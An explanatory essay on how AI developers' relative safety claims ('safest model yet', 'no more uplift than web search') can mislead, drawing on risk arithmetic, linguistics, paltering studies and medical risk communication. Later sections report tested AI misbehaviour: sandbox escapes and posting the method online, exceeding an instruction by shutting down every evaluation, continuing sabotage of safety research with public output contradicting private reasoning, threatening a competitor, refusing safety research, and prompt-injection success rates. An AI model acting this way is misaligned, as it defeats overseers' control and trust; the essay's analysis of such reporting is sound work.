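# Relative safety claims by AI developers: "safest model yet", "safer than competitors" and "no more uplift than web search"

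## What relative safety claims say, and the three kinds of comparison

In a relative safety claim, an AI developer describes how dangerous a model is by comparing it with something else. The comparison can be with the developer's own earlier models, with competitors' models, or with what people could already do without the model.

Developers have made claims of all three kinds. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, says that Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable language model, "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date". ("Aligned" means, roughly, that a model behaves as its developer intends.) Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published two months later, says that Mythos 5 "shows more aligned behavior than models from other developers". OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for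 LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave people "at most a mild uplift" over the internet alone on research tasks related to biological weapons. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the baseline tools.

All three statements may well be true, but readers can't tell from them how large the danger is, though it is easy to read "best-aligned" and "mild" as describing its size. When does a true comparison mislead, and what would a developer have to add to prevent that?

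A comparison is often the best available measure of a model's safety. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, calls it generally sensible to ask how much risk a model adds to some baseline, because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, which leaves little evidence for estimating their probability. A comparison can still be meaningful when the probabilities on both sides are uncertain. OpenAI adopted a similar principle for its biology study and measured risk as improvement over existing resources. Researchers had already shown that models would share dangerous biological information, but not that a model made such information easier to get than a search engine did.

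### Absolute, relative and marginal risk

Call the risk with a new model R1, and the risk in the baseline R0. The baseline is the situation or system with which one compares the model. Both R1 and R0 are absolute risks: how likely a harm is, and how large, over a stated period, without reference to anything else. Three quantities then need separate names:

- absolute risk: R1
- relative risk: R1 / R0
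- marginal risk: R1 − R0

Ordinary speech runs the last two together ("riskier than" can mean either), but they behave very differently. A line of algebra connects them:

R1 − R0 = R0 × (R1/R0 − 1)

So the ratio alone never fixes the addition. One also needs the baseline. Suppose the harm is an attack that kills a million people and the period is a year:

| Baseline (R0) | With the new model (R1) | Relative risk (R1/R0) | Marginal risk (R1 − R0) |
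|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | −1 in 100 |

"Twice as risky" correctly describes both doublings, but doubling a risk of 1 in a million adds one expected death a year, while doubling a risk of 1 in 100 adds 10,000. The bottom row matters most for safety claims. The developer in that row can truthfully announce a model half as risky as its previous one, even though the new model is still 5,000 times as risky as the model that doubled a risk of 1 in a million.

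Ratios without baselines also appear in real risk reports. In a footnote to its April 2026 report, Anthropic gives a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe" as an example of a very large increase in the likelihood of major harm. The footnote doesn't include the starting likelihood. A 50% increase adds 1 in 2,000 if the likelihood was 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 20 if it was 1 in 10. Anthropic probably could not have given the starting likelihood with any confidence, which is the difficulty Williams and colleagues describe, but readers still need it to work out the absolute increase.

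Ratios also change with what one chooses to count. On its Transparency Hub, a website with plain-language summaries of its safety tests, Anthropic (2026) reports that the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of a set of harmful coding requests, against 66.6% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. That difference of 17.7 percentage points is an increase of about a quarter in the share of requests refused, or a decrease of more than half in the share not refused, from 33.4% to 15.7%.

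### Where the claims appear

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with stricter and looser safeguards, runs to more than 300 pages and reports tests in areas including chemical and biological weapons, hacking, child safety, alignment and ordinary capability. Other cards are much shorter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, compared the 150 pages for an earlier Anthropic model with Google's short overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they did not publish (Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*). The system card for v3.2, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2025, did not mention any safety tests before release, according to Transformer's *The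 problem with DeepSeek*. Anyone who wants to check a claim that one model is better than other developers' models may therefore have very little published evidence about the other models.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one in October 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models into tiers by capability, and a model's tier determines which controls OpenAI must have in place before it develops or deploys the model further. Anthropic has a threshold called CB-1, which a model reaches if it could substantially help someone with only basic technical training make a known kind of chemical or biological weapon.

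A threshold of this sort is the closest these documents come to stating a level rather than a comparison, since whether a model crosses it doesn't depend on earlier models. A developer can make both kinds of claim about the same model. Rediff's *New AI Models From Tech Giants Raise Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had placed its model Astra in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, the first model to reach it. That tier is a judgment about what Astra can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also compared Astra with earlier models, calling it a significant step forward "in both capabilities and alignment".

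Developers also use comparisons to decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stays below its higher thresholds because Claude Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests, stays below them. That inference seems fair, and it is as reliable as the finding about Opus 5.5 that it depends on.

In an uplift trial, experimenters randomly assign some participants to work with baseline tools, usually the internet, and others to work with the same tools plus the model. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and graders score the answers, ideally without knowing who had the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' average scores. OpenAI's study was a trial of this kind, with 100 participants. Estimating marginal risk from a difference in test scores requires further assumptions about who would attempt an attack and what else they would need.

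Most people who hear about a new model probably never open its system card. They see the launch announcement, which developers write largely for customers, or a news story based on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with engineering feats and solved physics problems, then covers speed and price, and then safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes the model as "generally safer to use in agentic contexts" than its predecessor, meaning when it uses tools to act on someone's behalf.

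The wording can shift between a launch post and its system card. In its June 2026 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model it had "made safe for general use", and warned that without safeguards the same capabilities could be misused to cause serious damage. "Safe" is a yes-or-no word, but in the summary of the system card, dated the same day, Anthropic graded the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" and added that general release had opened new pathways to harm.

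The readers of the full card are mostly specialists, and they too read by comparison. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that he has covered so many of these cards that he now concentrates on what is new.

### What a comparison leaves open

Behind any of these claims there are four things to ask: compared with what, on which measure, at what date, and from what level.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Williams and colleagues list four that people use for AI models: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier time, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The earlier time can be before modern AI, and one can also compare with a present in which other risky models are already out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic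 ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, which is less than a tenth of the rate for Mythos 5 (39%), about a seventh of the rate for Mythos 5.1 (21%), and nearly the same as the rate for Opus 5.5 (3.3%).

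Sometimes the baseline model was itself described by comparison. At the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described it as just as well-aligned as Opus 4.5, which it had called its "most-aligned frontier model to date". A reader who wants to know how well-aligned Opus 4.6 is has to go back at least two models, and the claims about those earlier models may also be relative.

The measure matters because developers usually test one ingredient of risk. In its risk reports, Anthropic separately estimates whether a model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. "Best-aligned" concerns only the attempt, and in the same report Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as higher than for previous models. Even two measures of alignment can give opposite rankings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 before its release and reported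 the results in Anthropic's card. Mythos 5 partly refused to help with AI safety research in 7.2% of cases, an improvement on 14.6% for Mythos Preview. But when the testers gave each model a record in which it had already begun to sabotage such research, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. The institute cautioned that models may never meet such a situation in real use. Still, these two results make it hard to say which model is better aligned, and a single ranking has to weigh one against the other.

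Relative safety claims can also go out of date. OpenAI's finding from January 2024 was about GPT-4. By June 2026 Anthropic believed that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemistry and biology. A claim can also become misleading when the comparison still holds but the estimated risk of the baseline model has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relied on the company's assessment of Fable 5, whose alignment risk it gave as "very low", and noted that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. (The summary of Fable 5's own card had said "low".) In August Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low rather than very low", because recent incidents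 in cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Opus 5 may have compared with Fable 5 exactly as before, but a reader who remembered only that it was no worse than a very-low-risk model would have been out of date within weeks.

The starting level is the hardest of the four to recover, partly because some tests cannot supply it. Many of Anthropic's alignment comparisons come from its automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes another in about 1,450 simulated scenarios and a third scores the behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The third model scores nearly every dimension in every scenario, including those where the behaviour is unlikely to come up. If a fault can appear in only 5% of scenarios, a model that scores 7 out of 10 for it in those scenarios and the minimum of 1 everywhere else averages 1.3, which looks close to perfect. Anthropic acknowledges this,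 describing the scores as "valuable primarily for comparing models". When the company does state a level of overall risk, it tends to use words that rank risks without giving their size, such as "very low but not negligible" in its report on Opus 4.6 and "low" since August 2026.

Some comparisons are published with the absolute rates behind them. Anthropic reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Anthropic also reports 1.0% for Opus 5.5, and 24.4% for Haiku 5.5 on tasks where it operates a computer through the screen. Its short description of the result was that Haiku 5.5 did "substantially better" than Haiku 4.5. A business that read only that description would not know that an attacker with 15 tries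 still had about a one in four chance of succeeding on the screen tasks.

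## How a true comparison can leave a false impression

A business owner might have read that Haiku 5.5 did "substantially better" against prompt injection and concluded that it could safely operate a computer. That conclusion would have been wrong, even though the statement was true. The mistake comes partly from what comparative words mean and partly from what readers reasonably infer from them.

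### What "safer" and "safest" mean

"Tall", "warm" and "safe" are gradable adjectives, words for properties that come in degrees. The textbook chapter LibreTexts' *Degrees* compares the scale behind such a word to an abstract measuring stick. In *Degree constructions*, a handout for linguistics students at Stanford, Potts (2022) treats the adjective as a function: "tall" takes a person and returns a height. If safety(x) stands for how safe x is, then:

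- "x is safe" means safety(x) ≥ s, where s is the standard for counting as safe
- "x is safer than y" means safety(x) > safety(y)
- "x is the safest" means safety(x) > safety(y) for every other y in the group

A model can be safer than another without meeting any standard of safety, since the safer of two dangerous models may still be dangerous. "Our safest model yet" is a stronger claim than "safer than our last model" because it covers all of the developer's earlier models, but it still doesn't include a standard. If the developer has only one earlier model, the new one only has to be safer than that.

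*Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) sorts gradable adjectives by whether the scale has an end and whether the standard depends on context, and shows that these two properties affect which modifiers an adjective accepts. "Tall" has no maximum, and its standard is different for toddlers and basketball players. People say "completely safe" but not "completely tall", which suggests that the scale of safety has a top end at zero risk. Hardly anything is that safe, so people mostly use a looser standard that depends on the purpose, as in "a safe ladder" or "a safe dose". Anthropic presumably meant a looser standard when it wrote that it had made Fable 5 "safe for general use".

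In the strict sense, if a new model is safer than the old one, the old one was not completely safe, just as a line can't be perfectly straight if another line is straighter. "Safer" logically guarantees nothing else about how safe either model is.

"Safe" also combines several dimensions. In *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives*, Sassoon describes the view that speakers weigh the dimensions of such words by importance and add them up. Two people who use different weights can then disagree about whether something is safe without either being provably wrong. The same is true of "safer" when a model does better on some dimensions and worse on others, as happened in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5. If a model does better on every dimension, the weights don't matter and the comparison is much more solid.

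A developer that advertises "a safer assistant" without saying what it is safer than might mean its last model, a rival's model, the same model without its safeguards, or asking strangers on the internet. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and the reader has to guess which one the developer checked. A customer choosing between two companies will probably take the phrase to mean safer than the other company's assistant, while a worried parent may take it to mean safer than they had feared.

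### Why "safest yet" reassures people when it ought to warn them

A statement routinely leads reasonable listeners to infer something beyond what it literally says, which is called an implicature. The philosopher Paul Grice, in *Logic and Conversation* (1975), explained these inferences by proposing that speakers and listeners expect each other to cooperate. He divided this expectation into several maxims, including quantity and relation. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the conversation's purpose requires, and no more. Under the maxim of relation, what they say should be relevant. When a teacher says that some of the students passed, listeners infer that some failed, because a cooperative teacher would have said "all" if all had passed.

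Applied to "our safest model yet", the same reasoning ought to produce alarm:

1. The reader wants to know how dangerous the model is.
2. "The model is safe" would answer that, and "our safest model yet" doesn't.
3. A cooperative developer that could truthfully give the answer would give it.
4. The developer didn't give it.
5. So the developer is not in a position to say that the model is safe.

A diner who asks whether the fish is fresh and hears "it's fresher than yesterday's" will probably suspect that it isn't fresh and order something else. Why don't people react the same way when a developer announces its "safest model yet"?

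One reason is that the inference is weaker than the one drawn from the teacher's words. "All passed" entails "some passed" (as long as there were students), so the teacher chose the less informative of two words. Neither "safe" nor "safest yet" entails the other, and a developer might write "safest yet" simply because the improvement is the news. The developer may also lack the evidence to say either "safe" or "unsafe". In that case the reader can conclude only that the developer can't vouch for the model's level of safety, which is still a warning, but a weaker one.

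The maxim of relevance can also support the opposite inference. Readers assume that a developer mentions an improvement because it bears on whether to use the model, and people usually announce improvements to things that were already decent. "Our best pizza yet" suggests that the earlier pizzas were good. Similarly, a reader may reason that the old model must have been safe enough because the company was already selling it, so a safer new model must be safe enough too. That argument works if the old model was safe enough and "safer" covers the whole risk. But Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model while rating its overall risk higher than that of previous models. A reader who applied this reasoning to "best-aligned" would have wrongly concluded that the overall risk had fallen.

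Trust also affects how readers take "safest yet". To read it as a warning, they have to notice that the developer hasn't said how safe the model is and treat that omission as evidence, which requires some suspicion of the developer. The diner had asked a direct question and could tell that the reply didn't answer it, but someone reading an announcement hasn't asked anything and sees the comparison at the top, where a direct answer would have been.

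People may not suspect a misleading answer even when they have asked a direct question. In *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017), 80 students each negotiated face to face to sell a plot of land to a buyer trained by the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development than for housing, and the researchers prompted the students to ask whether the buyer planned commercial development. All the buyers did, but only some admitted it. Others lied and said they would build homes, and a third group gave evasive answers that began "We have only ever developed residential property before", which was true in the scenario. A buyer who planned to build homes could have said so, and by Grice's reasoning the sellers should have wondered why the evasive buyers didn't.

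Immediately afterwards, 92% of the sellers who had heard the truth believed that the buyer's plans were commercial, compared with 8% of those who had heard the evasive answer and 3% of those who had heard the lie. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Sellers who had heard the evasive answer would accept $46.5 million on average, about $7 million less than sellers who knew the truth, and trusted their buyers just as much as those sellers did.

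The groups were small, with fewer than 30 sellers each, but the researchers found the same pattern among 98 pairs who negotiated by online chat. When the researchers told buyers to answer evasively but accurately, 83% of sellers wrongly believed that the buyer planned housing, compared with 38% when they told buyers to be honest. Even when told to be honest, a fifth of buyers gave true but misleading answers, which partly explains the 38%.

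A relative claim is harder to interpret when the reader doesn't know the absolute level of risk. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to fill in a missing number with a plausible one from experience. Most adults have some idea how common heart attacks are, but few have any idea how likely it is that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon this year, so "safer" may be the only information they have.

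### Paltering

Rogers and colleagues call the evasive answer about residential property a palter, which is a true statement used to create a false impression. They credit Frederick Schauer and Richard Zeckhauser (2009) with first drawing attention to the term in this context. Rogers and colleagues open with Bill Clinton's televised remark in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The remark was true because he used the present tense and the relationship had ended months earlier.

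It helps to compare paltering with its neighbours in a single invented case. Suppose a new model helps with 30% of a set of dangerous requests, and its predecessor helped with 60%:

| | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something false | "The model refuses these requests." |
| Vagueness | Uses words too loose to check | "The model handles these requests appropriately." |
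| Omission | Leaves a mistaken belief uncorrected | A customer remarks that the model surely refuses such requests, and the developer says nothing. |
| Paltering | States something true, expecting it to mislead | "The model helps with only half as many of these requests as its predecessor." |

Unlike a vague claim, a palter can be precise. "Half as many" is exact, and anyone can check it. Paltering also differs from omission because the speaker actively says something that encourages the false belief. Rogers and colleagues expected this to make it more effective than silence, since an omission works only if the listener already holds the wrong belief or fails to ask. Paltering still leaves something out, as the developer in the table does by never mentioning 30%.

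The example in the last row is a palter only if the developer expects it to mislead. If the developer believes that its readers know the 30% figure, or sincerely thinks that 30% is harmless, the same words are an ordinary comparison. Outsiders usually can't tell what the developer believed, so it is often better to ask whether a claim misleads readers than whether the developer was paltering.

People seem to feel less guilty about paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, than about lying. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people online to imagine selling an unreliable used car. Some could either tell the truth or lie ("This car has never had problems"), while others could either tell the truth or palter by saying how smoothly the car drove. Lying gave an 80% chance of a $1 bonus and paltering only 60%, yet 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could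 lie.

Once listeners learn of paltering, they judge it more harshly than the palterers do. In the face-to-face experiment, the researchers eventually told the sellers what the buyers had planned. The sellers then rated the buyers' honesty on a scale where 7 meant very honest. They gave truthful buyers 5.99, palterers 2.98 and liars 2.32, and the difference between palterers and liars was not significant. In the online chats, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while their sellers rated it at 2.8. If developers are like these buyers, many will regard a true but misleading comparison as roughly honest and be surprised when readers don't.

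In another experiment with 255 people, participants rated their own ethics lower when they had paltered in reply to a direct question (2.74 out of 7) than when they had volunteered the same misleading fact (3.41). By that standard, "it's our safest model yet" is worse as an answer to a legislator who asks whether the model is safe than as a line in a launch post.

One of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page about who collected this paper's data, three of her four co-authors report that the only data she helped collect came from a survey of executives. The fourth, Zeckhauser, answered that he did not know. In that survey, 52% of 184 executives said that they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said that they lied. Those percentages warrant some caution, but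 the points above do not rely on them.

### How people read relative and absolute figures

Most research on how people understand comparisons of risk comes from medicine. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* lists the use of relative instead of absolute figures as one way health messages fall short of honesty. The standard example is breast cancer screening. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) notes that a 25% reduction in the risk of dying from breast cancer means that one fewer woman in 1,000 will die of it.

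Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review by Akl and colleagues, combined 35 studies containing 83 comparisons between formats. People thought a treatment's benefit was larger when researchers described it as a relative reduction ("cuts the risk by half") than as an absolute reduction ("from 10% to 5%"), by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. Relative figures were also more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations, a fairly large effect for a change of wording. People understood the two formats about equally well. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and none of the comparisons measured what people went on to do.

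A newer review, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), covered 101 studies and reached similar conclusions for the general public. It found strong evidence that relative differences make a treatment seem more effective, though that rating rested on only two findings, which agreed. It also found moderate to strong evidence that relative differences have more influence on what people intend to do. There was too little evidence to conclude whether format affects trust in the information.

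Benda and colleagues also report that people worried less about a side effect when they read that it would affect 3 more people in 100, on top of the 10 in 100 already affected, than when they read the same increase as 13 in 100 against 10 in 100. Marginal risk is naturally stated in the first format, so a developer that reports the risk its model adds may cause less concern than one that reports the totals, even if it also gives the baseline. Those studies did not measure which level of concern is right.

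These experiments mostly asked how big a change seemed, whereas the question about AI claims is what people conclude about the risk that remains. Farmer and colleagues come closest to testing this. In March 2019 they arranged for the BBC News website to show readers one of two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a condition in which memory and thinking decline. One version said that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chance of the condition by 50%. The other gave the absolute figures, which were about 9 in 100 among people who ate that much and 19 in 100 among those who ate less than one portion. Readers could click through to a survey at the end, and the researchers analysed 1,093 responses.

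Of the readers who had seen only "50%", 189 estimated the two absolute risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the true 19 and 9. But 97% of them were wrong, and the median error on the higher figure was 11 in 100. The errors cancelled out across the group, so the accurate medians don't help an individual decide what to eat. Thirty of the 189 gave figures in which the risk rose with mushroom consumption, when it should have fallen. Readers of the absolute version mostly remembered the numbers exactly. This comparison is rather uneven, because they only had to recall what they had read, but giving people the numbers does work.

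The researchers warn that the median estimate might not be as accurate for a rare or obscure risk, such as a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. It seems even less likely to be accurate for large-scale harm from AI. When readers share a misconception about the level of risk, they err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out.

Readers of the two versions found the story equally interesting and, on average, equally easy to understand. But readers of the 50% version rated their understanding lower if they first had to estimate the absolute risks, probably because trying to do so made them notice what they didn't know. Launch posts don't ask readers to make such an estimate.

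Professional training does not seem to help much. The Cochrane review found no differences between health professionals and consumers. Farmer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 68% of doctors judged a drug effective when told that it lowered mortality by 2 percentage points, and 94% did when the same result was given as a relative reduction. Patients gave almost the same answers (67% and 90%). *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* found that most dentists misread the benefit of a gum treatment in either format. The risk of losing several teeth without treatment was 4 in 100. Many dentists who read that treatment was 25% effective concluded that it would save 25 patients in 100 from that outcome, when it would save only one.

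A relative figure can exaggerate bad news as easily as good news. In October 1995 the British Committee on the Safety of Medicines warned that new "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried about twice the blood clot risk of older pills. The Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?* gives the absolute risks as 1 in 7,000 women for the older pills and 2 in 7,000 for the new ones. It describes a mass panic in which women stopped taking the pill, followed by an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the next year.

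The evidence behind that story is messier than the simple lesson about relative risk that people often draw from it. An early newspaper report, The Independent's *Pill panic led to 3,000 abortions*, put the number far lower, before official figures existed. *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* (1997), a study of prescriptions, found that the number of women on the pill barely changed and that the main effect was a switch from newer to older types. Researchers also disputed whether the risk had doubled, though a later analysis of a large British database, reported in Hollander's *Most Refined Analysis to Date Confirms Link*, again found a higher risk with the newer pills. The warning clearly changed which pills women took, but how many pregnancies it caused is much less certain.

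The same findings could have supported different headlines. In The Independent's *Health*, Ann Furedi, who studied the effects of the scare, argued that the government could have announced that the pill was safer than previously thought. The article adds that the risk of a clot is twice as high in pregnancy as on a third-generation pill. The newer pills were more dangerous than the older ones, safer than pregnancy, and possibly safer than people had believed the pill to be. All three comparisons could be true, but a woman who heard any one of them would still not know that the risk was 2 in 7,000.

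In a manual for managers of chemical plants, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic (1988) ranked types of risk comparison by how well they expected the public to receive them. The top rank included comparing the same risk at two different times and comparing it with an official standard. Comparing a risk with doing nothing, or with another way of achieving the same end, came next. Comparisons between unrelated risks, such as living near a chemical plant and driving a car, came last. By that ranking, "safer than our last model" would be in the top rank, along with "below the regulatory limit".

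The ranking was based on experience and judgment. Emilie Roth and colleagues (1990) tested it by asking four groups of people to rate the acceptability of 14 example statements from the manual, and found no correlation between those ratings and the manual's predictions. Even an accurate ranking would only have predicted which comparisons people accept, and people can accept a comparison that leaves them badly wrong about the risk.

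None of these experiments tested claims about AI models, so applying their results to "best-aligned" or "safest yet" is an extrapolation. The biggest difference is that people in the medical studies usually saw a number, such as 50%, while an AI developer's headline often has none. Researchers could easily repeat the BBC experiment with two versions of a launch post, one containing the comparison and the other the absolute test results, and ask readers how likely they think the harm is.

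### When a true comparison misleads

The case against a particular comparison needs four premises:

1. The comparison is true.
2. It invites readers to form a belief about how large the risk is.
3. That belief is false, or nothing the readers have seen supports it.
4. The developer could have foreseen this.

If all four premises hold, the developer has misled its readers, whether or not it meant to. If it did mean to, it was paltering. Hard cases show where each premise can fail.

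The argument assumes the comparison is true mainly to set aside simpler complaints, since one can just say so if "safer" is false. If a model improved in one way and got worse in another, the comparison may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. Strictly, the first premise, that the comparison is true, then fails. But the rest of the argument only needs the comparison to be not provably false, because a reader who takes a disputable "safer" to mean "safe" is misled at least as badly as one who does so with a true "safer".

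The second premise is harder to defend when the readers are experts. Someone who has read the last ten system cards already has a view of how dangerous these models are, and "better than the previous one" will only adjust it. A relevant job title is not enough to assume this, because the doctors and dentists in the studies were experts in medicine and still misread the figures. Knowing the baseline and applying it seems to protect a reader. Whether a comparison is misleading therefore depends on who reads it, and the same sentence may inform the specialists who read a system card but mislead the customers who read the launch post.

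If a small model with no dangerous abilities is described as "safer than its predecessor", readers who conclude that it is safe are right. But if they had only the comparison, they would have believed the same thing about a dangerous model, so the third premise includes unsupported beliefs as well as false ones. The argument relies mostly on this premise for catastrophic risks, where the developer itself often doesn't know the level of risk and nobody can show that a reassuring belief is false.

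It is fair to expect more care from developers who make safety claims than from companies that sell light bulbs, because readers of safety claims can't easily correct their own mistakes. People accept "our brightest bulb yet", although it also invites an unsupported belief. A customer who wrongly concludes that the bulb is bright finds out on switching it on, and has lost very little. But after using an AI model for a month, a user has learned almost nothing about whether it could help someone cause a disaster.

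A developer may put the comparison in its launch post but leave the caveat and the absolute rates to page 90 of the system card. That disclosure helps. Anyone who wants the absolute rates can find them, journalists and reviewers can report them, and a company bent on deceiving people would probably not have published them. But the caveat corrects only the beliefs of people who read it, and developers know that most of their audience won't. It also shows that the developer had the figures and understood why they mattered, which makes it harder to claim that the misunderstanding was unforeseeable.

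Moving the caveat up to the headline would help, though perhaps less than expected. Benda and colleagues report a high-credibility finding that a treatment seemed more effective when researchers presented the relative reduction alongside the two absolute percentages, so the relative figure still influenced people who had the full information. In a study of patients that Farmer and colleagues cite, only 28% could correctly identify the absolute benefit of a medicine from its baseline and relative change. A developer that gives only the baseline and the ratio should therefore expect most readers to get the absolute change wrong.

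## "Safest model yet": comparison with the developer's own earlier models

When a developer calls a model its safest yet, it usually means that the model did harmful things less often in tests than the developer's earlier models did. The harm a model causes also depends on how much people use it and how bad each failure is, and both tend to rise as models become more capable. A new model can therefore cause more harm than an older one even if it fails less often.

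### How harm can grow while the failure rate falls

A simple formula separates the three parts:

expected harm = failures per task × number of tasks × damage per failure

Expected harm is the average amount of harm to expect over some period, such as a year. Suppose a developer brings out a model that fails a fifth as often as the last one. Customers trust it more, so they give it twenty times as many tasks. Some of the new tasks are more important, and the average failure now does twice as much damage:

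| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | ÷ 5 |
| Tasks per year | 1 million | 20 million | × 20 |
| Failures per year | 1,000 | 4,000 | × 4 |
| Damage per failure | $1,000 | $2,000 | × 2 |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $8 million | × 8 |

"Safest yet" is true of the failure rate, but the expected harm is eight times as large. To keep the expected harm at $1 million, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate fortyfold, to 1 in 40,000.

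Customers may still be right to switch. The expected damage per task has fallen from $1 to 40 cents, and if customers bear their own losses, $8 million in expected damage may be worth accepting for 20 million finished tasks. But if the damage falls on strangers, as it would in a cyberattack or an epidemic, they face eight times the harm and may get none of the benefit.

The increase of $7 million isn't necessarily the marginal risk either. If people would otherwise have done the extra tasks and made $10 million worth of mistakes, the new model has reduced harm overall. If nobody would have attempted them, all the damage from those tasks is additional.

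For catastrophes, the damage per failure is the hardest number to estimate, because very rare failures can account for most of it. If one failure in a million costs $10 billion, that alone adds $10,000 to the average damage per failure, five times the figure in the table. A developer could study thousands of failures without seeing one that severe.

### Mythos Preview: the best-aligned model and the riskiest

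Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin" in the model's April 2026 system card. Two sentences later, the company wrote that the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released.

Mythos Preview cooperated with testers' attempts at misuse, and showed behaviours related to deception, less than half as often as Opus 4.6, previously Anthropic's most capable model. In one test, the model had to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with no human to consult and a tempting but destructive shortcut available. Mythos Preview did something destructive 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5% of the time, the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. It also cheated less on impossible coding problems than any of Anthropic's earlier models.

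A few results got worse. An external partner ran a sabotage test similar to the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. An early version of Mythos Preview carried on undermining AI safety research in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview carried on, what it wrote for others to read contradicted its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. In a vending-machine business simulated by the testing company Andon Labs, an early version of Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to dictate the competitor's prices. Anthropic considered the weakness in the sabotage test fairly narrow, which seems reasonable given how many other measures improved.

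Anthropic explained how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest by comparing it to a seasoned mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places, which can more than cancel out the extra care.

The analogy fits the formula well because the guide makes fewer mistakes per hour but spends more hours where a mistake is fatal. Anthropic gave three reasons why the same happens with a more capable model. The model can do more harm when it acts badly, particularly if it is good at hacking. It often solves problems in ways ordinary users find hard to follow, so mistakes are harder to notice. And because it usually works, people give it more freedom and watch it less. All three can increase the damage per failure, and the last also increases the number of tasks.

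The analogy also suggests that developers can reduce the risk by limiting where a model is used, since a seasoned guide is safer than a novice on the same easy path. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, mainly because of the model's hacking abilities, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that was hard to reverse.

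Anthropic had already seen the effect internally, in a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked an early version to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down every similar evaluation that anyone was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured computer and contact the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher found out through an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

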